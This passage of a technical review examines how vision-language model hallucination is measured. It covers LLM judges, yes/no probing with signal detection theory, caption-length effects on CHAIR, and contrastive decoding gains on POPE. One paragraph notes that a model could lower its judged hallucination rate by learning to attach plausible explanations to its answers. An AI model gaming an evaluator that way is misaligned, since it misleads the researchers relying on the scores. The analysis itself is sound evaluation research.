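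Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with human raters. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges from the GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 families scored the same 250 VLM answers, and their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.90, but judges could agree this closely if they all favored the same kind of wrong answer.

### Correct details that the judge can't check

A judge that never receives the image, as in MMHal-Bench, can penalize a model for describing more of the image than the annotators did. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, gives an example. When asked how many people were in a picture, a model correctly answered that there were four, two adults and two children. The reference information gave only the number of people, so GPT-4 treated the detail about adults and children as false and gave the answer a low score.

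Prabhu and colleagues also had people rate answers from four VLMs for helpfulness and truthfulness, and compared the ratings with those of three language-model judges. On truthfulness, the correlations were only 0.20 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Prometheus-2, a model trained for grading. On helpfulness, they ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. These correlations seem to be calculated across individual answers, so they are naturally lower than Yan and colleagues', which are calculated across models and average out many errors. All three judges are also small or old by current standards. Still, they agreed with people less on truthfulness, which a hallucination benchmark needs to measure, than on helpfulness.

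### Judges that see the image but hardly use it

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that giving the judge the image makes little difference to how often it agrees with people. They used two collections of answer pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer, and measured how often a VLM made the same choice. On one collection, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and both collections, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

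The judges mostly chose the more informative answer. In one example, the question was about a park's name, which isn't visible in the image. One answer said so, and the other invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

To measure this bias, Zou and colleagues compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. The gap was 59 points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

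Informative answers tend to be longer, and *Flex-Judge* (2025) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4V and Gemini favor long answers over concise correct ones. But length explains only part of the gap, which fell to 45 points for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash when Zou and colleagues equalized answer lengths. Telling the models to ignore length would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

The bias toward informative answers is easy to overlook because those answers are often better. In one of the collections, people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs, and several judges were right more than 65% of the time. When Zou and colleagues included equal numbers of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they preferred the less informative one, accuracy dropped to around 55%, close to chance.

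A judge can miss a false claim because it misperceives the image, or because it perceives the image correctly when questioned but doesn't use that perception when grading. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) documents both failures. The park example is the second kind, and it resembles models that name an object in a caption but answer "no" when asked whether it is present.

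### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an explanation by keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Fourteen VLMs judged 96 wrong and 84 correct answers without a reference answer, first without an explanation and then with one supporting the answer.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
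|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Wrong answers rejected, hallucination questions only | 50.9% | 30.0% |

The judges themselves could answer only about half of the questions, which helps explain the low rates in the first column. The change between columns shows that explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, with no clear change on average in their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would hardly notice this shift.

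The content of the explanation mattered, since generic text unrelated to the question made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. Explanations that used persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

Rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average among the eight open judge models, and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers than before, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions.

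If a benchmark used such a judge without a reference answer, a VLM could lower its measured hallucination rate by learning to justify its answers. A judge given a reference with little detail and no image may reject true details, while a judge given the image but no reference may accept false ones. Two judge-scored benchmarks could therefore err in opposite directions on the same model if it gives detailed answers, with one overstating its hallucination rate and the other understating it.

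### Replacing the judge model

Developers update and withdraw commercial models, so a benchmark often remains in use after its original judge has changed or become unavailable. Kaul and colleagues chose open language models for THRONE partly for this reason. MMHal-Bench originally used GPT-4 as its judge, and Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o.

Most evidence on how changing the judge model affects scores comes from other kinds of test. *MLIRBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark about compilers, compared GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as judges of nine models. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 Mini stayed within 1.15 points of the original scores on a 100-point scale. GPT-4.1 scored every model higher, by 1.2 to 6.7 points. The top three models kept their order, and below them only models with adjacent ranks swapped places. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, also found that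 capable judges preserve the broad ranking but use different scales. Its rankings were least stable in the middle, and less stable for visual output than for text.

If MMHal-Bench behaves similarly, researchers can't compare ratings from papers that used different judges, and a mitigation gain of a tenth of a point means little unless the same judge scored the model before and after. Even then, judges may favor some models over others. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that judges prefer their own text, though this preference is hard to separate from a real difference in quality. GPT-4o is the judge for HQH and also scored best of the 30 model versions tested. It may well have deserved first place, but the human check covered only open models, which left out GPT-4o.

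### Asking for separate decisions

Yan and colleagues designed HQH to avoid ratings on a scale. It has 4,000 questions about images, 500 for each of eight kinds of content, such as existence, count, color and spatial relations. The judge decides whether the main answer means the same as the reference answer, then counts additional claims that contradict the image. A response counts as a hallucination if its main answer is wrong or at least one additional claim is false.

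HQH's scores correlate at 0.96 with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for MMHal-Bench, and its repeat reliability is above 0.99. Having the judge make separate decisions probably helped, but Yan and colleagues also removed unclear questions and wrong reference answers by hand, and HQH has about 40 times as many questions as MMHal-Bench. To isolate the effect of separate decisions, researchers would need to score the same answers with and without them.

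Counting the additional claims catches errors that yes/no scoring misses. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32% of the questions, the second-lowest rate of any model. When false additions were also counted, its rate rose to 42% and it dropped to fifth. Qwen-VL added little to its answers, and its rate stayed at 40%.

However, HQH counts any main answer that doesn't match the reference as a hallucination, so a model that says it can't tell what color a car is would get the same mark as one that invents a color. HQH's judge also works from text alone, so it can recognize a false addition only if the text covers that part of the picture. Yan and colleagues chose a text-only judge because an earlier study had found that language models given detailed image descriptions can judge better than VLMs given the image.

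DatologyAI's claim-by-claim judge had a third option for claims that the reference captions didn't address, such as the mood of a scene, and left these out of the score. But it still counted an object as unsupported if no reference mentioned it and it "should reasonably be visible." An object that all three human captions omitted could therefore count as a hallucination.

### Checking answers with programs

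Prabhu and colleagues reduce the judge's role further in PROVE, a benchmark of 10,600 questions. They start from human-written captions that average 136 words and convert each into a scene graph, a list of the objects in the image with their attributes and relations. GPT-4o then writes questions and answers, and a short program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. If the program fails or returns a different answer, they discard the question. Human annotators checked 170 questions and found 98% of the reference answers correct.

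These programs verify only the questions. A language model scores a VLM's response by first breaking it into small statements, such as "there are four puppies" or "the puppies are labradoodles." Helpfulness is based on how much of the reference answer these statements recover. Truthfulness is based on the share of statements that match the scene graph or, according to an image-recognition model, the picture itself. A correct detail missing from the reference answer can still count toward truthfulness, which solves the problem of the two adults and two children.

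PROVE's helpfulness score correlates with human ratings at 0.81. Its truthfulness score correlates at 0.57, well above the three judges' 0.20 to 0.32, but overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because the image-recognition model accepts claims too readily. Without that model, the score underestimates truthfulness by 15% and the correlation falls to 0.39. The truthfulness scores of the twelve VLMs tested ranged only from 82.2 to 87.3, so a bias of this size could change their ranking if it affected some VLMs more than others.

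The matching is also poor at detecting small differences that make an answer wrong. Asked what time a pocket watch shows, GPT-4o answered 10:10 and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 12:00. The correct answer is 8:30, yet both received truthfulness scores above 75 out of 100. PROVE compares statements by how similar their meanings are, and two statements about the time on a watch are similar even when the times differ.

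## Can the scores tell fabrication from answer bias, caption length and general ability?

A person can confirm that a model's answer is wrong without knowing why the model gave it. A false "yes" may come from misreading the image or from a bias toward answering "yes", and a caption may contain more wrong objects because it is longer. A score can therefore match human ratings and still rank models partly by answer bias, caption length or general ability.

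### Sensitivity and the threshold for "yes"

The eight models in Long and colleagues' study had similar sensitivity as measured by signal detection theory, which also measures how readily a model says "yes." In the theory, as described in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. On POPE, the signal is the object, and the evidence tends to be stronger when the object is in the image. But some absent objects look likelier to be there than some present ones, so any threshold produces errors.

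Let $H$ be the share of "yes" answers to questions about present objects, and $F$ the share of "yes" answers to questions about absent ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for present and for absent objects, in standard deviations. The threshold, $c$, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive $c$ means that the model leans toward "no," and a negative one that it leans toward "yes."

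Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 2. The table shows its results at three thresholds on a test like POPE, where half the objects are present.

| Threshold | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 toward "no" | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| Neutral | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 toward "yes" | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 83.3% |

If the model moves from the first threshold to the second, accuracy rises by about three points and F1 by more than five, although its ability to recognize objects hasn't changed. On the 1,500 absent-object questions in one version of POPE, false "yes" answers would more than double, from about 100 to 238. Reporting only accuracy or F1 would make this look like less hallucination.

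Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions don't prevent this. A model that always says "yes" can't score above 50%, but answer bias still lowers accuracy, because accuracy at any given sensitivity is highest with a neutral threshold. F1 also favors "yes" answers, so it differs between the first and third rows even though accuracy is the same.

### Real models with different thresholds

We can calculate $H$ and $F$ for the early models Yan and colleagues tested. With half the objects present, $H$ is accuracy plus the yes rate minus 50%, and $F$ is 50% plus the yes rate minus accuracy. This assumes every reply counted as "yes" or "no."

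| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to absent objects | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.7% | 11.2% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5% | 16.3% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 79.1% | 3.4% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Otter | 66.1% | 59.8% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.5 | −1.2 |

Qwen-VL is less accurate than either LLaVA model, but it said "yes" to far fewer absent objects and has slightly higher sensitivity. With a neutral threshold, its accuracy would be about 85.5%, the best in the table, but its false "yes" rate would rise from 3.4% to 14.5%.

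Answer bias explains much less of the poor results of the lowest-scoring models. With neutral thresholds, Otter would reach about 72% and MiniGPT4-Llama2 about 60%, so both would still be well behind. POPE's wrong "yes" labels also affect these estimates, because they make a model that answers correctly seem to lean toward "no."

The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models, without images, on whether a text was written by AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the threshold toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as the theory assumes.

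The choice of questions can change $c$ too. In Li and colleagues' study, InstructBLIP's yes rate was 55% on the random version of POPE and 69% on the adversarial one. It said "yes" to about 93% of the present objects both times, but its false "yes" answers rose from about 16% to 45% of the absent objects, because those objects were more plausible in the adversarial version. A higher yes rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become more inclined to agree.

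### Can a benchmark remove the bias?

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) adds two figures to POPE's usual scores: the share of absent objects that the model correctly rejects, and the distance of its yes rate from 50%. In the invented example, the first figure falls from 93.3% to 84.1%, so a reader would see that the model wrongly accepts more absent objects even though its accuracy rises.

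Other tests pair a "yes" question with a "no" question. Chen and colleagues describe a score called Accuracy+, which gives credit only when both answers are right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. But the threshold still affects the score. If the two answers are independent, a model with a $d'$ of 2 scores about 65% with the threshold that leans toward "no" and 71% with the neutral one.

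AMBER's existence questions are all about absent objects, so a model that always says "no" gets a perfect score on them. They also give no hit rate, so nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity from them. Calculating $d'$ also requires a correction when a model always gives the same answer, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks VLMs whether two photos show the same animal, adds half an answer to each count for this reason.

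Even how a script extracts answers can affect the benchmark result. It may search the reply for "yes" or "no," or compare the model's scores for particular tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) argues that the choice of tokens is a confound.

A user who asks whether an image contains a dog and receives a false "yes" has been misinformed, whether the model misperceived the image or was biased toward answering "yes". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats both as causes of hallucination, misperception as a failure of sensitivity and bias as a threshold that is too low. On this view, $d'$ measures recognition, and replacing accuracy with it would exclude the bias that a hallucination benchmark should also detect. The false "yes" rate is a closer measure of fabrication, as long as the hit rate appears next to it.

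A model that wrongly agrees that an object is present may not mention it unprompted. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked mPLUG-Owl about ten commonly hallucinated objects in images that didn't contain them. It said "yes" more than 80% of the time, but only about 10% of its descriptions mentioned the objects it had affirmed. They conclude that the questions exploit a bias toward "yes" and don't reflect hallucination. The result does show that false "yes" answers are a poor guide to what this model writes, but the gap between the two rates exaggerates how much the behaviors differ, since a description names only a few objects.

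### Longer captions contain more errors

Caption metrics have no yes rate, but they depend heavily on caption length. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, had twelve VLMs describe 256 COCO images with each of 25 instructions. The same instruction could produce 12 words from InstructBLIP and 87 from LLaVA. Across the 25 instructions, the correlation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination score ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for CHAIRi and from 0.91 to 1.00 for CHAIRs, depending on the model.

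Longer captions raise CHAIRs partly because they name more objects. If every object a model names has an 8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 22% chance of containing an error and one with eight objects has a 49% chance. CHAIRi would stay at 8% in both cases. In practice CHAIRi rises too, so the objects in longer captions must be wrong more often.

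In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with the same prompt and greedy decoding, changing only the maximum output length.

| Limit | Average length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 54.9 | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% |
| 512 tokens | 97.2 | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% |

Greedy decoding gives both captions the same opening, so we can estimate how accurate the extra text was. For every 100 real objects in the images, the short captions name 66.3 of them plus about 4.4 absent ones. The long captions name 80.3 plus about 11.9. The extra text therefore adds 14 real objects and 7.5 absent ones, an error rate of about 35%, compared with 6% in the opening. (This counts each object once per caption, which CHAIR doesn't strictly do.)

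We can also analyze these figures with signal detection theory, again assuming three COCO categories per image and counting each named category as a "yes." $d'$ is about 3.4 with either limit, but the threshold drops from about 1.3 to 0.9 with the longer one. Longer text lowers the threshold for naming an object, much as a bias toward "yes" does on POPE, so CHAIRi doubles although the model recognizes objects as well as before.

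### Is length itself the cause?

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors simply accumulate as a model writes. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images and recorded how far into each response hallucinated objects appeared.

In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in both cases, and earlier still with each further sentence of description in the prompt.

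Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is context. In their account, a model produces a description meant to be complete without repetition, so when it runs out of objects it can recognize, it fills in others. The cropping experiment is better evidence for this because it leaves less to describe without adding any text. The longer prompt also leaves less to describe, but it adds text, so the model could also be relying more on text and less on the image.

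The invented objects weren't random, either. When Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each image, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses. The position measure is limited because it records where errors occur in a response, not how many there are. But the results make it unlikely that word count alone determines when a model starts inventing objects.

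### Errors per caption, per character and per claim

The simplest way to control for caption length is to divide the number of hallucinated objects by it. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hallucinated objects per 100 tokens because its method makes LLaVA-1.5's captions slightly shorter. The rate fell, which the paper presents as evidence that the improvement isn't due to shorter captions.

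That conclusion doesn't follow, because errors aren't spread evenly through a caption. In Xing and colleagues' data, cutting the captions short lowers the number of hallucinated objects relative to length by about 35%, with no change to the model. A small reduction in length would have a smaller effect, but dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove it.

The choice of denominator can reverse a result. DatologyAI trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter VLM, one on its usual data and one on data selected to be concise and correct. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports enough about them to calculate three error rates.

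| Measure | Usual data | Selected data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated mentions per caption | 2.45 | 1.98 | −19% |
| Hallucinated mentions per 1,000 characters | 1.00 | 1.99 | +99% |
| Share of checked claims that were unsupported | 18.5% | 16.7% | −10% |

DatologyAI attributes the improvement per caption to brevity and describes the two models' accuracy per character as similar, but its figures imply that errors per character doubled. That increase doesn't show that the second model was less truthful, because its captions were 59% shorter and made more claims per sentence. Errors per claim is the fairest of the three measures here because claims, unlike characters, can be true or false.

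How strongly length matters also depends on the scoring method. Across DatologyAI's 14 models, hallucination measured by word matching had a rank correlation of 0.94 with caption length, while precision measured by an AI judge didn't track length. In other judge-scored tests, longer answers could score either better or worse. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that among text-only answers, those an AI judge labeled as hallucinated were consistently longer than the rest, but judges that compare two answers often favor the longer one.

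### LeHaCE: comparing models at equal length

Wei and colleagues propose LeHaCE, which compares models at the same caption length. A researcher gives a model several instructions, records the average length $\ell$ and the hallucination rate for each, and fits a straight line:

$$\text{hallucination rate}(\ell) = \beta\ell + \alpha$$

The model's score is the height of the line at a chosen length. The slope $\beta$ is a second score that measures how quickly the model gets worse as it writes more. The table shows CHAIRi for five of the twelve models on COCO.

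| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 0.14 |
| Qwen-VL | 3.4% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 0.10 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 0.05 |
| LLaVA | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 0.05 |
| Otter | 8.8% | 12.7% | 16.6% | 20.5% | 0.19 |

InstructBLIP is the best of the twelve models at 20 words but sixth at 80, while LLaVA moves from eleventh to fifth. The rankings at the two lengths correlate at only about 0.37, so choosing a common length doesn't settle which model hallucinates least.

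LeHaCE makes scores steadier across instructions. With eight instructions in each set, InstructBLIP's average CHAIRi varied between sets by 36% of its mean, and its LeHaCE score by 10%. With only three instructions, the line sometimes fitted so poorly that LeHaCE did worse than a plain average. The steadiness doesn't extend to new images. Gemini-Pro-Vision ranked first at 80 words on COCO but seventh on NoCaps, which has more varied objects.

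Controlling for length is appropriate when the instruction sets the length. If one researcher asks for a sentence and another for a paragraph, the resulting difference in CHAIR reflects the instructions rather than the models. The control is less appropriate when the model chooses the length. Suppose CHAIRi rises with length along the same line for two models, from 6% at 40 words to 12% at 100. Asked to describe an image, one model stops after 40 words because it has named everything it can recognize, and the other continues to 100. LeHaCE gives them the same score, although the share of mentioned objects that are invented is twice as high in the second model's description.

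If Zheng and colleagues are right that models invent objects once they run out of recognizable content, then stopping at that point is part of not fabricating, and a comparison at equal length doesn't measure it. But a comparison that ignores length can reward a model for saying almost nothing. *HallE-Control* (2023) found that InstructBLIP, which had very few hallucinations, named only 0.8 objects per caption, so the paper balances both caption length and the number of objects named. Models could also be compared at equal coverage.

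### Do hallucination scores add anything to general ability?

A stronger VLM may hallucinate less for the same reasons that it reads charts and answers questions better. A hallucination benchmark would then mostly duplicate an overall score. AI models that score well on one test do tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

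Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine this for VLMs, but none isolates hallucination:

- *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models on reading documents. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, and it fell to 0.09 after controlling for general ability.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, used results for more than 100 models. On MMBench, a broad test, most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 among the bottom 50 models, and less among the top 50. They name object hallucination as a field in which benchmarks could be compared with each other, but ran that comparison only for mathematics.
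- *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) correlated a new visual test with 13 benchmarks for subjects such as mathematics, physics and medicine.
- *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found too few published scores for such an analysis of robotics-related benchmarks, and ran 159 missing evaluations to fill the gaps.

The public data behind the study of 100 models would allow only part of the missing test. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues list from that data include HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, but not CHAIR or MMHal-Bench.

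Existing results do let us work out how strong the influence of general ability would have to be. In Long and colleagues' study of eight models, captions and POPE had a rank correlation of 0.76. If $g$ is general ability, the correlation that remains after controlling for it is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

If general ability correlated at 0.6 with both the caption scores and POPE, the correlation between the two after controlling for ability would be 0.63. It would fall to 0.33 if ability correlated at 0.8 with both, and to zero at 0.87. Correlations of 0.8 are common among VLM benchmarks, so general ability could plausibly explain much of the agreement between the caption scores and POPE. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

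Comparisons within model families suggest that general ability isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 both did worse than their predecessors on captions and on POPE in the same study, but Qwen3-VL did much better than Qwen2.5-VL on MMHal-Bench. However, newer models aren't always stronger. In DatologyAI's tests, InternVL3.5-2B averaged 56.0% accuracy on 20 benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for InternVL3-2B.

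DatologyAI's two 2-billion-parameter models differ only in training data, which makes them a cleaner comparison. The model trained on selected data scored 66.0% on the 20 benchmarks, and the other scored 54.1%. That 11.9-point gap is more than half the range across the 14 models. The share of caption claims that the judge found supported was 1.8 points higher for the model trained on selected data, about a sixth of the range on that measure. A large gain in general ability came with a small gain in caption accuracy, although this is one pair of small models and one judge.

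Answering habits may be more independent of ability. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 compact VLMs on seven measures, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user, correlated at no more than 0.26 with any of the others. If the readiness to say "yes" is also only weakly related to general ability, it could lower a yes/no benchmark's correlation with overall scores. A low correlation is therefore evidence of discriminant validity only if the remaining differences in benchmark scores come from fabrication.

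### Which format is exposed to what

| Format | Answer bias | Length | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no probing | Strong: the threshold changes accuracy and F1 directly | Weak, since only the "yes" or "no" counts | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Caption-based | None from agreeing with questions, but longer text lowers the threshold for naming objects | Strong, especially for CHAIRs | Probably partial, from little evidence |
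| Judge-scored | Possible where a question assumes something false | Present, but in no fixed direction | Probably strongest, and unmeasured |

MMHal-Bench is probably the most affected by general ability because it tests and rewards much more than avoiding invented objects. AMBER's combined score has the weaknesses of both its parts, so a model could improve it by answering "no" more often and writing shorter descriptions, without getting better at recognizing what is in an image.

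## Do better yes/no scores from contrastive decoding mean less hallucination?

Contrastive decoding runs a VLM twice for each token, once normally and once with its input or processing impaired, and uses the difference to choose the token. It needs no training, so researchers can add it to any open model, and they often cite POPE scores as evidence that it works. But applying the best-known version to LLaVA-1.5 can raise POPE accuracy even while the model wrongly answers "yes" about more objects that aren't in the image.

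### Subtracting an impaired run

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They reason that a VLM relies on expectations from its training when the image is very unclear. In their example, adding noise to a photo of a black banana makes "black" less probable, and the model favors "yellow" and "green." If hallucinations come from such expectations, a token that scores well even with a noisy image is suspect, so VCD lowers its score.

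At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token $y$. It does this with the original image $v$ and again with a noisy copy $v'$. If $x$ is the question and the text so far, VCD uses the score

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)$$

where $\alpha$, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a model scores "yes" 0.5 below "no" with the original image and 2 below with the noisy one. VCD computes $2 \times (-0.5) - (-2) = +1$, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes." This is an improvement if the object is there and the noise hid it, but an absent object with the same scores would also get a "yes."

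Other versions leave the image unchanged and impair the model's run in another way. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tell the model that it is a confused object detector, a method known as ICD. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the instruction unchanged too, but after the first few layers of the impaired run, it keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention.

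All three methods add a plausibility constraint. Subtraction can promote an absurd token just because the impaired run scored it even lower than the normal run did. The constraint therefore discards every token whose probability in the normal run, $p(y)$, is too far below that of the most probable token:

$$p(y) < \beta \, \max_w p(w)$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to stay in.

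### More "yes" answers, right and wrong

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B using greedy decoding with and without VCD. We calculated the last two columns of this table from the accuracy and yes rates they report.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes rate | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
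| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the false "yes" rate is again 50% plus the yes rate minus accuracy. For the COCO questions, this gives 2.1% without VCD (50 + 39.2 − 87.1) and 7.8% with it (50 + 46.4 − 88.6).

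The COCO set has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. With VCD, the model said "yes" to about 130 more present objects and 85 more absent ones. Accuracy rose because the new correct answers outnumbered the new errors, but hallucinated objects increased from about 32 to 117. In signal detection terms, the threshold for "yes" dropped and sensitivity fell slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.5.

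Leng and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. In an appendix, they report that VCD with greedy decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's precision from 97.3% to 91.8% and raised its recall from 76.3% to 84.6%. Those figures imply that false "yes" answers rose from 2.1% to 7.6% of the questions about absent objects, so the increase isn't specific to Yin and colleagues' setup.

On the GQA questions, the model already answered "yes" slightly more than half the time. VCD raised the yes rate further, and accuracy fell by almost three points.

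Even the gain in correct answers on COCO may partly reflect labeling errors. Neuhaus and Hein found that about 9% of POPE's "yes" labels were wrong, so some of the extra "yes" answers were probably marked correct for objects that weren't there.

VCD favors "yes" because it subtracts the model's output on noisy images, and that output leans toward "no." With only the noisy images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 28.2% of the COCO questions and was 76.7% accurate. Its false "yes" rate was therefore about 1.5%, lower than with the clear images. The noise made the model miss objects on these questions, whereas VCD depends on noise making the model report objects that aren't there.

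Yin and colleagues report that SID's impaired run also leans toward "no", with a yes rate of 23.6% and an accuracy of 79.0% on the COCO questions. One of these figures must be wrong, because half the questions ask about objects that are present, and a model with that yes rate can't have an accuracy above 73.6%.

### Two sham methods

To test whether extra "yes" answers are enough to produce such gains, Yin and colleagues devised two methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, again with false "yes" rates calculated from the published figures.

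| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | False "yes", random | False "yes", adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Prompt to say "yes" | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 4.6% | 16.5% |

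Changing close calls to "yes" gave higher accuracy than VCD on all three versions of POPE and fewer false "yes" answers on the random and adversarial versions. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the prompt alone raised accuracy on the random version from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD.

The sham methods also fail where VCD fails. On the adversarial GQA questions, changing borderline answers to "yes" lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%. The gains therefore seem to depend on whether a model initially answers "yes" too rarely for the question set.

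The sham methods show that a bias toward "yes" is enough to produce gains of this size, but a method with the same benchmark score could still work differently, for example by raising the score of "yes" mainly when the object is present. The sham methods alone therefore can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding doesn't mitigate hallucination at all.

### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

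Leng and colleagues' main results compare VCD with direct sampling, which picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. This is a weak baseline for yes/no questions. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked about a cell phone that isn't there and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, always answers "no," while sampling wrongly answers "yes" about one time in eleven.

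The plausibility constraint removes this error without any contrast, because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. With two possible answers and $\beta$ at 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below about 9.1%.

On COCO's random questions, Leng and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with sampling and 87.7% with VCD. In their appendix, they report 87.1% for greedy decoding alone, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding accounts for 3.8 of the 4.4 points gained.

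Yin and colleagues also applied the constraint alone to sampling. On the adversarial GQA questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for VCD. Despite the similar accuracy, the false "yes" rate was about 28% with the constraint and 36% with VCD.

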